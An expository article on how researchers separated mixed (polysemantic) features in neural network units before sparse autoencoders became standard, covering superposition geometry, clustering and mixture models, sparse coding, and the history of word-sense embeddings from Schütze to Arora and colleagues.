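# How researchers separated the features mixed in single neurons before sparse dictionary learning became standard

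## What a mixed unit is and what it takes to split one

A neural network converts its input into numbers at each layer, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. An obvious starting point is the single unit, which is one number in a layer's output. Some units respond almost only to one kind of thing, such as curved edges or dog heads. Many others respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers call these units polysemantic, or mixed. Since about 2023, researchers have usually separated mixed features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns many directions and describes each output of a layer as a sum of a few of them.

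Researchers were separating mixed representations long before sparse dictionary learning became standard. They clustered the contexts in which a word occurs, fitted mixture models to a layer's outputs, sorted the images that excite one neuron, matched units against labelled pictures and factorised tables of activations. These methods make different assumptions about how a layer stores information, and a little geometry, mostly in two dimensions, is enough to show the drawbacks of each assumption.

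### Units, features and facets

A unit is one coordinate of a layer's output, and is often called a "neuron", "filter" or "channel". In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, a unit is one filter applied at every position. The activation vector is the list of all unit values in a layer for one input, or for one position or token (a word or piece of a word) within it. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) studied an image classifier whose third convolutional layer has 384 filters, so each position in the image has an activation vector of 384 numbers at that layer.

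A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "wheel" or "legal text". This definition is vague, and attempts to make it precise have not gone well. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three alternatives. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". "Any property that people understand" excludes properties the network has learned but nobody has yet named. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit of its own, but conceded that it is slightly circular. The vagueness matters in practice because whether a unit counts as mixed depends on what counts as one feature. For example, a unit that responds to gold bars, flour and gravel looks mixed, but it could represent the single feature "things sold by weight".

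Some units respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To look for a common thread, the researchers synthesised images that activate the unit as strongly as possible. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, all recognisable, but no shape that the three shared. Units like this make it hard to read an algorithm off a network's weights. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

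The word "facet" comes from Nguyen and colleagues. A facet is one of several visibly different kinds of input that excite the same unit, whether or not those kinds are related in meaning. Their example is the unit for the class "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront seen from the car park. In Olah and colleagues' terms, both this unit and 4e:55 are multifaceted, but only 4e:55 is polysemantic, because its facets are unrelated in meaning. They also describe a dog-head unit that takes input from separate units for left-facing and right-facing heads in earlier layers. So a researcher who finds several clusters of pictures behind a unit has found facets, but clustering can't show whether the unit is mixed. The researcher still has to judge whether the facets are related in meaning.

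### Polysemanticity is an observation, superposition an explanation

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in units. Superposition is the hypothesis that it occurs because the layer stores more features than it has units, along directions that are not all at right angles to each other. The literature often treats the two as one idea.

Evidence for the hypothesis came first from InceptionV1. In one of its later layers, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer's weights spread the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, leaving no unit dedicated to cars. Because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network keeps more units free for other uses.

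Elhage and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately by training a tiny network to represent five features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Packing features together this way causes interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so interference affects them less. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes from this that frequent or safety-critical features may need directions with less interference. The room for extra features also grows fast with width,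 because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones rises exponentially with n.

If a layer holds more features than units, some of its units have to be mixed. The inference does not run backwards, because mixed units have other possible causes:

- The features may be few enough to fit but lie at an angle to the units. There is some reason to expect alignment in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, since this makes the axes special. In a word embedding (the vector that stands for a word), nothing does. One could apply a random invertible linear map to all the vectors, undo it in the next set of weights, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates.
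- Training may start badly. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that random initialisation makes a constant fraction of features collide, and that mixed units result even where units outnumber features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits the same group with two more accidental causes, sparse regularisation and noise.
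- The computation may call for a mixture. A network can multiply x by y through the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with some units following x + y and others x − y. A unit of the first kind goes up when either number is large and looks mixed, though the layer has only two quantities to store.
- Features may not be directions at all, in which case the whole picture of crowded directions is the wrong one for them.

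*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* calls superposition a widely accepted explanation for mixed units, and it probably does account for a good share of them in real networks. That share matters for the choice of method, because a change of axes separates features that merely lie at an angle to the current axes, but not features that outnumber the axes.

### Two units, then three features

Take a layer of two units whose values may be positive or negative. Suppose that "cat" lies along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "car" along (0.6, −0.8). An image with a cat of strength a and a car of strength b then gives the activation vector a(0.8, 0.6) + b(0.6, −0.8). Both units are mixed. Unit 1 goes up for cats and for cars; unit 2 goes up for cats and down for cars. Three quite different images put unit 1 at exactly 0.6:

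| Image | Cat strength | Car strength | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faint cat | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| A clear car | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| A faint cat and a faint car | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.175 |

Unit 1's value alone doesn't contain the information needed to tell these images apart, so we need the values of both units. The two directions are perpendicular (0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0) and each has length one, so taking the dot product of the activation vector with each direction recovers the two strengths exactly. For the last row, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.175) = 0.375, which is the cat, and 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × (−0.175) = 0.5, which is the car. Geometrically, this rotates the axes by about 37 degrees and flips one of them. In this example, polysemanticity is complete, but there is no superposition.

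A third feature, "tree", can be added along (−1, 0). A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the third has to overlap with at least one of the others. "Tree" overlaps with both, with a dot product of −0.8 with "cat" and −0.6 with "car". Rotation can't recover the three strengths because rotating two coordinates gives only two coordinates. Some images also become indistinguishable. For example, a cat of strength 0.8, a car of strength 0.6 and a tree of strength 1 add up to (0, 0), the same vector as a blank image.

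Elhage and colleagues test for this by writing the feature directions as the columns of a matrix W. The layer exhibits superposition if WᵀW, which contains the dot products between all pairs of directions, has no inverse. For cat and car, WᵀW is the identity matrix, which is invertible. Adding tree makes the determinant zero, so WᵀW no longer has an inverse.

Definitions of superposition vary a little. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) use the term for any linear code in which some pair of features is not perpendicular. That includes two features at 60 degrees to each other in a two-unit layer, although a linear map that stretches as well as turns would separate them perfectly. No linear map can separate all the features when there are more features than units.

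### Clusters and mixtures

The oldest remedy is to group the activation vectors and hope that each group has one meaning. In its commonest form, k-means, one fixes a number K of groups and looks for K centres μ₁, …, μ_K that minimise

$$\sum_i \min_k \lVert x_i - \mu_k \rVert^2 ,$$

the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre. The algorithm starts from K guesses, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. It stops at a solution that no small step improves, which need not be the best one and depends on the guesses.

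A mixture model replaces the hard assignment with a probability. It treats each vector as a draw from one of K component distributions, component k having weight π_k and density f with parameters θ_k:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, f(x;\theta_k), \qquad \gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k f(x_i;\theta_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j f(x_i;\theta_j)} .$$

The quantity γ_ik is the responsibility of component k for vector i, that is, the probability that the vector came from that component. Expectation-maximisation fits the model in alternating steps. The E-step computes all the responsibilities from the current parameters. The M-step refits each component to the data, with each vector counted in proportion to its responsibility, and the likelihood of the data never falls from one round to the next. With N vectors in all and N_k = Σ_i γ_ik, the new weight is π_k = N_k/N. If the components are Gaussian, the new centre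 and covariance are

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}\, x_i, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}\,(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^{\top} .$$

If all the Gaussians have the same round shape and their width shrinks towards zero, every responsibility goes to 0 or 1 and the method becomes k-means.

Often the direction of a vector carries the meaning and its length is a nuisance. Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, had text documents in mind, where length mostly reflects how long the document is. They scaled every vector to length one and used the von Mises-Fisher density, the counterpart of a round Gaussian on the surface of a sphere:

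$$f(x;\mu,\kappa) = C_d(\kappa)\,\exp(\kappa\,\mu^{\top}x).$$

Here μ is a mean direction, κ measures how tightly the vectors cluster around it (κ = 0 spreads them evenly over the sphere), d is the number of dimensions, and C_d(κ) is a constant that makes the total probability one. The E-step is as before. The M-step computes r_k = Σ_i γ_ik x_i, then sets μ_k = r_k/‖r_k‖ and R = ‖r_k‖/N_k, which is near 1 for a tight cluster and near 0 for a scattered one. The exact equation for κ involves a ratio of Bessel functions, so Banerjee and colleagues use the approximation κ_k ≈ (Rd − R³)/(1 − R²). *Small-Variance Nonparametric Clustering on the Hypersphere* (2016) gets a hard version with deterministic updates by letting κ go to infinity, the counterpart of shrinking the Gaussians. The corresponding version of k-means, spherical k-means, assigns vectors by cosine similarity instead of distance.

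Responsibilities are the probabilities that a vector came from each component, though they are easy to misread as amounts of each feature. Suppose two round Gaussians of equal width and weight are centred at the cat and car directions. An image with a full-strength cat and a full-strength car lands at (1.4, −0.2), at distance 1 from both centres, so each Gaussian gets a responsibility of one half. An image with both at half strength gets the same responsibilities, as does a blank image at (0, 0). The model assumes that every vector came from exactly one component, so equal responsibilities mean only that the two components are equally likely to be the source. They can't show that both features are present, because responsibilities always sum to one.

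The distinction still matters in recent work. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, fit a von Mises-Fisher mixture to the vectors of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. They use the responsibilities as amounts, writing each vector as roughly Σ_k γ_k μ_k, a blend of concept centres. A vector is only a blend in this sense if its responsibilities are divided among several clusters, which may seldom happen in many dimensions. For d = 512 and a moderately tight cluster with R = 0.5, the approximation gives κ ≈ 341. If two equally weighted clusters are both this tight, a vector whose cosine is only 0.1 higher with one centre belongs to that cluster at odds of about e³⁴ to one, or several hundred trillion to one. Looser clusters give less extreme odds, but in 512 dimensions a soft assignment can easily give one cluster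 nearly all the responsibility.

### Sparse coding

Sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, drops the assumption that each vector has a single source. It looks for a set of m directions d₁, …, d_m, called atoms, such that every activation vector is nearly a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j d_j + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_j \text{ nonzero.}$$

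The method chooses both the atoms and the weights to minimise the sum of ‖ε‖² over the data. There may be more atoms than units, which makes the method a candidate for separating features in superposition. In practice the fit alternates between two steps, like the two methods above. It finds a few good weights for every vector with the atoms held fixed, then improves the atoms with the weights held fixed. Finding the best k weights is computationally hard in general, so many versions drop the limit of k and add a penalty λΣ_j|a_j|, which pushes most weights to zero. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search for weights with a single trained layer that computes them all at once.

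In the three-feature layer, an image with a cat and a tree, both at full strength, gives (−0.2, 0.6). Simple products with the three directions are 0.2 for cat, −0.6 for car and 0.2 for tree, so both features in the image appear faint. Sparse coding instead searches for a non-negative sum of at most two atoms that reproduces the vector, and the only one is cat 1, tree 1. Every nonzero vector in this plane has a unique solution of this kind, because the three directions divide the plane into three wedges, each narrower than a half-turn. A vector inside a wedge is a unique positive mixture of the wedge's two edges, and a vector along an edge needs only that edge's direction. The solution is no longer unique if all three features may be present, as the earlier example of cat, car and tree cancelling to zero shows.

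Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, provides a general form of this trade-off. Klindt and colleagues quote the result that if at most K of N possible features are active, they can be recovered with high probability when the number of units M exceeds something on the order of K log(N/K). This guarantee assumes that the feature directions are already known, whereas sparse coding has to learn them from the same data, which is harder.

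*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes clustering as sparse coding with k = 1, where each vector may use only one atom. If the atom's weight must be 1, the sparse coding objective is identical to the k-means objective. If the weight is free, the result is slightly different. For a vector x and an atom d of length one, the best weight is xᵀd and the remaining error is ‖x‖² − (xᵀd)², so x goes to the atom with which it is best aligned. Vectors are then grouped by direction rather than position, much as in spherical k-means, and a vector that represents a cat strongly lands in the same group as one that represents it faintly.

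### The price of one cluster per vector

Suppose a layer represents 20 features and any three of them are active at a time. There are 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 such combinations. If a method assigns each vector to a single cluster, it needs a centre for every combination to record which features are present. Sparse coding needs only 20 atoms, one per feature. In a layer of 50 units, that means estimating 57,000 numbers for the centres, compared with 1,000 for the atoms.

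There are also fewer examples of each combination than of each feature. In 1,000 vectors with three random features apiece, each feature appears about 150 times, while the average combination appears less than once. With 1,000 features and five active at a time, there are more than eight trillion combinations, and no dataset contains an example of each.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, gave the general version of this argument a decade before sparse autoencoders became popular. Clustering algorithms, Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour methods all need a number of parameters proportional to the number of regions they distinguish. With sparse coding, the number of regions that can be distinguished grows exponentially with k, the number of nonzero entries. The gain comes from reusing parameters, since what the method learns about "wheel" from one image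 applies to every other image with a wheel, whereas each cluster has its own parameters. Bengio and colleagues also mention an intermediate approach, in which several clusterings run in parallel and a vector gets one label from each.

How much this counts against clustering in practice depends on the data. The figure of 1,140 holds only if features combine freely, but real features tend to occur together, as wheels do with roads and whiskers with fur. If only 30 of the combinations ever occur, 30 clusters will cover them, and a cluster for "wheel, road and windscreen" may be more useful to a reader than three separate atoms. Bengio and colleagues list natural clustering, the tendency of different categories to occupy well-separated regions, among the assumptions a good learner can exploit. However, feature strengths vary from image to image even within one combination, so the vectors fill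 a cone rather than gathering at a point. K-means represents each cluster by a single point, so it tends to cut the cone into several pieces. A mixture model whose components each have their own directions of variation can cover the cone with one component.

### Inputs, vectors or labels

Methods that claim to split a mixed unit do not all split the same thing.

Some methods sort the inputs that excite one unit, usually its top-activating examples, which are the inputs from a dataset that activate it most. Nguyen and colleagues' facets, for example, leave the grocery-store unit unchanged but separate its pictures into produce and storefronts. In the two-unit layer, the pictures that excite unit 1 could be sorted into cats and cars, but only by using the sign of unit 2. Sorting one unit's inputs therefore requires information from the rest of the layer or some other description of the images.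 It can also miss features that are absent from the list it starts from. A full-strength cat puts unit 1 at 0.8 and a full-strength car puts it at 0.6, so a short list may contain no image of a car alone. Trees will never appear on the list because they drive unit 1 down. They also leave unit 2 at zero, so a survey of what excites each unit would miss trees even though the layer represents them.

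Other methods divide the activation vectors of a whole layer rather than targeting a particular unit. K-means, mixture models and sparse coding work this way when applied to a layer's outputs, and Yu and colleagues' CLIP mixture is a recent example. Trees are no longer missed, because these methods treat (−1, 0) like any other vector. They produce clusters or atoms for the layer, so anyone interested in unit 1 has to work back from those, for example by checking which atoms have a large first coordinate.

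Another approach is to split a neuron's label without changing its activations. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) do this for neurons in language models in *NeuronScope*. Their system breaks what a neuron responds to into small components of meaning, clusters these into distinct modes, and revises the explanation of each mode against the neuron's activations. The resulting explanations track those activations better than explanations written in a single pass. For unit 1, such a system might replace "cat" with the more accurate "cat or car", but if a new image puts the unit at 0.6, we still can't tell from the label which of the two is in the picture.

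## Word senses: from clustering contexts to sparse coding, 1998–2018

Computational linguists ran into mixed representations early, because most methods for turning words into vectors give each spelling a single vector. "Suit", for example, has one vector for both lawsuits and clothing. These methods compute a word's vector from the words that occur near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Word senses are a convenient test case because dictionaries list them, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a layer of an image classifier.

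Researchers tried two ways to separate a word's senses. The older method clusters the passages in which the word occurs. The later one decomposes the word's finished vector without returning to the text.

### Clustering a word's contexts

Schütze (1998), in *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination*, set the pattern for the first remedy. The method has three steps:

1. Give every word a vector of counts, recording how often each of, say, 1,000 chosen words occurs within 25 words of it. In a two-word illustration, "judge" occurs 300 times near "legal" and 75 times near "clothes", while "robe" has counts of 133 and 200. The cosine between (300, 75) and (133, 200) is 0.74.
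2. Give every occurrence of the ambiguous word a context vector, the sum of the vectors of the words around it. Words spread evenly over many documents, such as "idea" and "help", count for less. A passage containing "law", "judge" and "statute" gets a vector that points towards "legal", even if the "suit" in it doesn't.
3. Cluster the context vectors by expectation-maximisation into a number of groups fixed beforehand. The centre of each group is a sense vector, and a new occurrence of the word belongs to the sense with the nearest centre.

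The second step allows two passages to end up close together without sharing any words, as long as their words tend to occur near similar words. Using more groups gives finer senses. With few groups, Schütze could separate "space" as in outer space from "space" as in limited extent. With more, he could also separate "office space" from "exhibition space".

Schütze also remarked that the ordinary vector for "suit" is the sum of the vectors for its two senses. This is exact when the vector records counts of neighbouring words, since every neighbour of "suit" comes from either a legal passage or one about clothes. Schütze therefore abandoned the word's vector and returned to the individual passages.

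Later work still clustered contexts but changed other parts of the method. The survey *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2018) describes Reisinger and Mooney's 2010 method as the first of a new generation, usually called "multi-prototype". Reisinger and Mooney represented each context directly by its words, which avoided computing a sum of word vectors for every passage, and clustered the contexts with a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions. Unlike k-means, this mixture gives each cluster its own concentration, so clusters can be tight for narrow senses and loose for broad ones.

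Huang, Socher and colleagues (2012) returned to averaged word vectors, now taken from a neural network, and clustered them with spherical k-means. They then labelled every occurrence in the corpus with its cluster, as though "plant" in cluster 1 and "plant" in cluster 2 were different words, and trained new vectors on the relabelled text. This was slow, taking about a week to learn senses for 6,000 words from a corpus of almost a billion words.

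Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*, merged the clustering and the training into one pass. They started from skip-gram, a method that trains a word's vector to predict the words around it. In their version each word w has one global vector v_g(w), K sense vectors and K context centres μ(w, 1), …, μ(w, K). When w turns up in the text with neighbours c₁, …, c_n, the model averages their global vectors and picks the sense whose centre is closest:

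$$s = \arg\max_k \; \cos\Big(\mu(w,k),\ \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i} v_g(c_i)\Big).$$

It then adjusts the vector of sense s to predict the neighbours better, updates the centre of s to include the new context, and leaves the other senses of w unchanged. The sense vectors therefore improve while the clusters are still forming. Training 300-dimensional vectors on the same corpus took six hours.

The standard version gives every word three senses (K = 3). A second version starts each word with one sense and adds another whenever a context's cosine similarity to every existing centre falls below a threshold. For "net", the first version learned senses related to sport, arithmetic and profits, and the second also learned one for television stations.

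### What the clusters were worth

The usual test was a set of 2,003 word pairs that Huang and colleagues had collected, each word shown in a sentence. People rated how similar the two words were in those sentences, and a model's score is the rank correlation between its similarities and theirs, times 100. There are several ways to compare two words that each have several vectors. Neelakantan and colleagues reported four:

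| Model | One global vector per word | Average over all pairs of senses | Average weighted by fit to the sentence | Single best-fitting sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, 300 dimensions | 65.2 | – | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues, 50 dimensions | 58.6 | 62.8 | 65.7 | 26.1 |
| Neelakantan and colleagues, three senses, 300 dimensions | 65.3 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| Neelakantan and colleagues, flexible number, 300 dimensions | 65.5 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 59.8 |

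The best score, 69.3, beats a single skip-gram vector by about four points. About half of that gain comes from averaging over all pairs of senses, which ignores the sentence. Picking one sense to fit the sentence, shown in the last column, gives the worst score in every row with more than one vector per word, and all three scores are below plain skip-gram. This method should work well if the clusters were clean and the model could pick the right one for a sentence, so the low scores suggest that at least one of these conditions failed. On analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what", the new vectors got 64% right, compared with 67% for skip-gram and 12% for the vectors of Huang and colleagues.

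A fixed number of senses per word fits real vocabularies poorly. By Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar's count, about 83% of the words in WordNet, a large hand-made dictionary database, have only one sense, though common words tend to have more. Using three clusters per word splits a word with one meaning into three and still merges some of the meanings of "run". When Neelakantan and colleagues looked up "plant" in Huang and colleagues' vectors, the nearest words to one of its senses were "vine", "mute", "chalcedony", "quandong" and "excrete". The flexible version doesn't fix the number of senses, but someone has to choose a threshold for it.

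Another weakness is that the model clusters each word's contexts separately. It can find a garment sense of "tie" and a garment sense of "suit", but it doesn't record that they belong to the same topic. It has to learn about garments anew for each word, using only that word's occurrences, which is hard for rare words. The context words also remain ambiguous, since the model represents them by their global vectors.

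In *A Mixture Model for Learning Multi-Sense Word Embeddings*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) addressed the isolation of each word's clusters by using topics shared across all words as senses. They fitted 50 or 200 topics to the whole corpus. An occurrence could belong to several topics, because the model weighted each topic by the probability of the word given the topic times the probability of the topic given the document. This scored about 66.7 on the contextual test, well below 69.3. Their own carefully tuned single-vector skip-gram reached 66.4, so sharing topics helped little on this measure.

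### A word's vector as an average of its senses

Arora and colleagues returned to the sum that Schütze had noticed, which nearly everyone thought of as damage. They asked whether it could be undone using the word vectors alone. They posted the first version of their paper in January 2016 and the last in December 2018.

They began with a model of how text is generated. Each point in a text has a topic, which they call a discourse and represent by a vector c with as many dimensions as the word vectors. The probability of a word w is proportional to exp(c · v_w), so the most likely words are those whose vectors point the same way as c. The topic drifts slowly, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same c. When the model is fitted to Wikipedia, a given c concentrates its probability on roughly 100 words, which makes the topic quite narrow. The final version of the paper simplifies the model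 by drawing c from a Gaussian distribution and holding it fixed for a window of n words.

The first theorem connects a word's vector to its contexts. Take every window that contains w, average the vectors of the words in each window, then average over the windows, and call the result u_w. This is more or less Schütze's context vector, averaged over all the occurrences of the word. Under the model there is a matrix A, the same for every word, such that

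$$v_w \approx A\,u_w .$$

The second theorem is about ambiguous words, and the reason it holds is short. Suppose a word has two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times. Its windows are the windows of the first sense together with those of the second, so u_w is the average of u₁ and u₂, weighted by f₁ and f₂. A linear map turns a weighted average into the same weighted average of the mapped vectors, which gives

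$$v_w \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_2 .$$

Here v₁ and v₂ are the vectors the two senses would have had if each had its own spelling. The sum would hold trivially for word counts, but embedding methods such as skip-gram find their vectors by solving a nonlinear optimisation problem, so there was no obvious reason to expect it to hold for them.

Suppose "tie" occurs 1,000 times, 800 times as a garment and 200 times as a drawn match. If the garment sense has the vector (3, 1) and the match sense (−1, 4), the theorem predicts that the vector for "tie" will be 0.8 × (3, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, 4) = (2.2, 1.6). This vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the garment sense and 0.37 with the match sense, so it still reflects the rarer sense, though more weakly.

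We can't recover the two senses from (2.2, 1.6) alone, though, because it equals 0.6 × (3, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 2.5) but can also be written as a sum in infinitely many other ways. To identify the senses, Arora and colleagues also used the other words in the vocabulary. If "tie" has a garment sense, its vector should share a direction with those of "trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat".

### About 2,000 atoms for 60,000 words

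This is a sparse coding problem. Arora and colleagues started with about 60,000 word vectors of 300 dimensions, trained on three billion words of Wikipedia. They looked for about 2,000 directions such that each word vector is approximately a weighted sum of at most five of them. They fitted the directions with k-SVD, a standard sparse coding algorithm, and called them "atoms of discourse" because each should correspond to a topic in the model.

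Because there are so few atoms, many words have to share each one. If every word uses five atoms, there are 300,000 links between words and atoms, or about 150 words per atom. Each atom therefore has to capture something its words have in common, rather than describe "tie" alone. This connects the garment sense of "tie" to other garments without using a dictionary.

These were the five atoms for "tie", each shown by some of its nearest words:

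- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning, league
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

Of the five atoms for "tie", one matches the garment and two match the drawn match, one through football scores and the other through seasons and leagues. The atom for wires may reflect tying things together. The atom for opera singers is a mistake, as Arora and colleagues say the last one or two atoms often are. So even in this showcase example, the five atoms don't correspond to five senses. Giving every word the same maximum of five atoms also brings back a mild form of the problem of fixing the number of senses in advance. Arora and colleagues tried varying the maximum with word frequency, but found that it worked no better.

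The researchers chose the dictionary size by rerunning the algorithm from different random starting points. A large share of the atoms in one run had a very close match in another, and merging two dictionaries while dropping duplicates gave a dictionary of about the same size. The researchers discarded around 100 atoms that looked meaningless, either because they were used for a great many words or because no word was near them. A second round of sparse coding, applied to the atoms themselves, produced about 200 broader topics. The atom for biochemistry was roughly a sum of biology and chemistry.

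The method resembles clustering with overlapping groups because it uses five atoms per word instead of one, so "tie" can belong to both clothing and football. Nearly all the weights came out positive, although the fit allows negative ones. Arora and colleagues guess that this is because a word's appearances are easier to explain by the topics under discussion than by topics that are absent.

Others had already applied sparse coding to word vectors for different purposes. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) converted existing vectors into longer ones made up mostly of zeros, which did better than the originals on standard language tasks. *Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, by Yogatama, Faruqui and colleagues, describes vectors learned from billions of words with a penalty that arranges the dimensions in a hierarchy. Arora and colleagues credit Faruqui's group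 with the earlier use of sparse coding, but say that nobody had used it to separate the meanings of a word.

### Do trained vectors behave as the theorems predict?

The first theorem is easy to check because both sides of v_w ≈ A u_w can be computed from a corpus. Arora and colleagues fitted the matrix A on two thirds of the words, then used it to predict the remaining words' vectors from their contexts. The predicted ("induced") vectors had an average cosine of 0.94 to 0.96 with the real ones, depending on how much text went into the context averages. Without A, the context averages had a cosine of only about 0.58 with the real vectors.

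When Arora and colleagues clustered the context averages of a word, the words nearest to each centre were often meaningless. After they multiplied the centres by A, the nearest words made sense. The raw centres probably gave poor results because every passage contains words like "the" and "of", which pull any average of passages towards what all passages share. The multiplication did not change the clusters, so anyone who judged them by the words nearest to the raw centres would have discarded good ones. Neelakantan and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it uses the centres only to choose a sense and trains a separate vector to represent it.

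To test the claim about sums, Arora and colleagues created words whose senses they knew. They picked two unrelated words, replaced every occurrence of either with a made-up word, and trained a vector for it while keeping all other vectors fixed. (Schütze had also tested on artificial ambiguous words.) In the July 2016 version of the paper, the new vector lay close to the plane of the two original vectors, and the cosine of its angle with that plane averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A random vector in 300 dimensions would be far from the plane, so this is strong evidence that the new vector is a weighted sum of the old ones.

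The weights in the same experiment differ from those in the final version's theorem. The more common word had a weight of about 1, whatever the frequencies, and the rarer word had a weight of about 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r, where r is the ratio of the two frequencies. If one word is ten times as common as the other, this gives weights of 1 and 0.5, a ratio of two to one, whereas the theorem gives 0.91 and 0.09, a ratio of ten to one.

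The July 2016 version attributes the gentler decline to logarithms. Its vectors approximate pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. If the rarer word occurs with "whisker" 55 times more often than chance would predict, the logarithm is about 4. Merging it with a word ten times as common makes the new word 11 times as frequent as the rarer one, which subtracts log 11 ≈ 2.4 and leaves 1.6. The association shrinks to 40%, whereas a plain average would cut the rare word's share to 9%.

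A high cosine between predicted and actual vectors doesn't show which weights are right. If the two original vectors are perpendicular and equally long, weights of (1, 0.5) and (0.91, 0.09) produce vectors with a cosine of 0.93 between them, although the rare sense is several times stronger in the first, a large difference for anyone trying to find rare senses. The measured weights also scattered a good deal around the logarithmic formula (the correlation was 0.67), so the safest reading is that the actual vector is a weighted sum of the original vectors, with exact weights that depend on the training method.

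### Against human speakers

Arora and colleagues also tested whether the atoms match the senses that people recognise. They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in WordNet and had college students describe each sense with eight related words. For "axe" as a tool or weapon, these were "handle", "harvest", "cutting", "split", "tool", "wood", "battle" and "chop". In the test, which they called a police line-up, the algorithm is given a word and 20 such descriptions and has to pick out the ones that describe senses of that word. The rest are taken from other words.

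In the July 2016 version, when the algorithm picked four descriptions, 63% of its picks were correct and it found 70% of the true senses. Random picking would give about 18% and 20%. Science and engineering graduate students took the same test. The algorithm did about as well as the non-native English speakers among them, who had 7 to 10 years of English, but worse than the native speakers.

The result depended somewhat on the vectors. Both figures fell by less than one percentage point with GloVe, another popular embedding, and by about two and five points respectively with word2vec. Both fell by 23 points with vectors from an earlier method by Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), which were already sparse and non-negative.

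### Competitive, or significantly better?

Two papers co-written by Arora and Risteski differ on how far sparse coding beat clustering. The introduction to the final version of Arora and colleagues' paper calls the method "competitive". Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017), in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, describe the same work as representing senses "significantly better than clustering methods".

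The stronger wording fits the line-up test, where Arora and colleagues ran three clustering algorithms that build a graph of words related to the target and divide it into groups. All three did little better than chance. But other researchers had written this software to sort web search results, and its clusters were coherent without being senses of the word. One cluster for "abstract", for example, consisted of "dog", "dogs" and "breed". Such a cluster does no harm in web search, because a query for "abstract" doesn't return pages about dogs, but it lowers the score in a line-up. Arora and colleagues said that they hadn't tried to improve the clustering or the procedure for matching clusters to senses. The July 2016 line-up also left out the methods from Schütze to Neelakantan, which cluster passages instead of graphs of words.

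In the final version, comparisons with that line of work are much closer and harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues list a correlation of 0.567 for Neelakantan and colleagues on the contextual similarity test, but Neelakantan's group reported 0.693, which the 2017 mixture-model paper also quotes. The lower number is close to what Neelakantan's group got by choosing a single sense per word, so the two papers may have used different scoring rules. Arora and colleagues also compare their method with that of Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2017), who cluster a word's contexts geometrically, but their text and table give conflicting results for two senses per word.

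"Competitive" is therefore the better description. Sparse coding clearly beat one family of clustering methods, which had been designed for another task, and roughly matched the methods that cluster contexts. Its practical advantages are easier to defend. It needs only the finished word vectors, while the graph methods have to process the corpus and, by Arora and colleagues' estimate, are orders of magnitude slower. It also gives all words a common set of topics, which clustering each word separately can't do.

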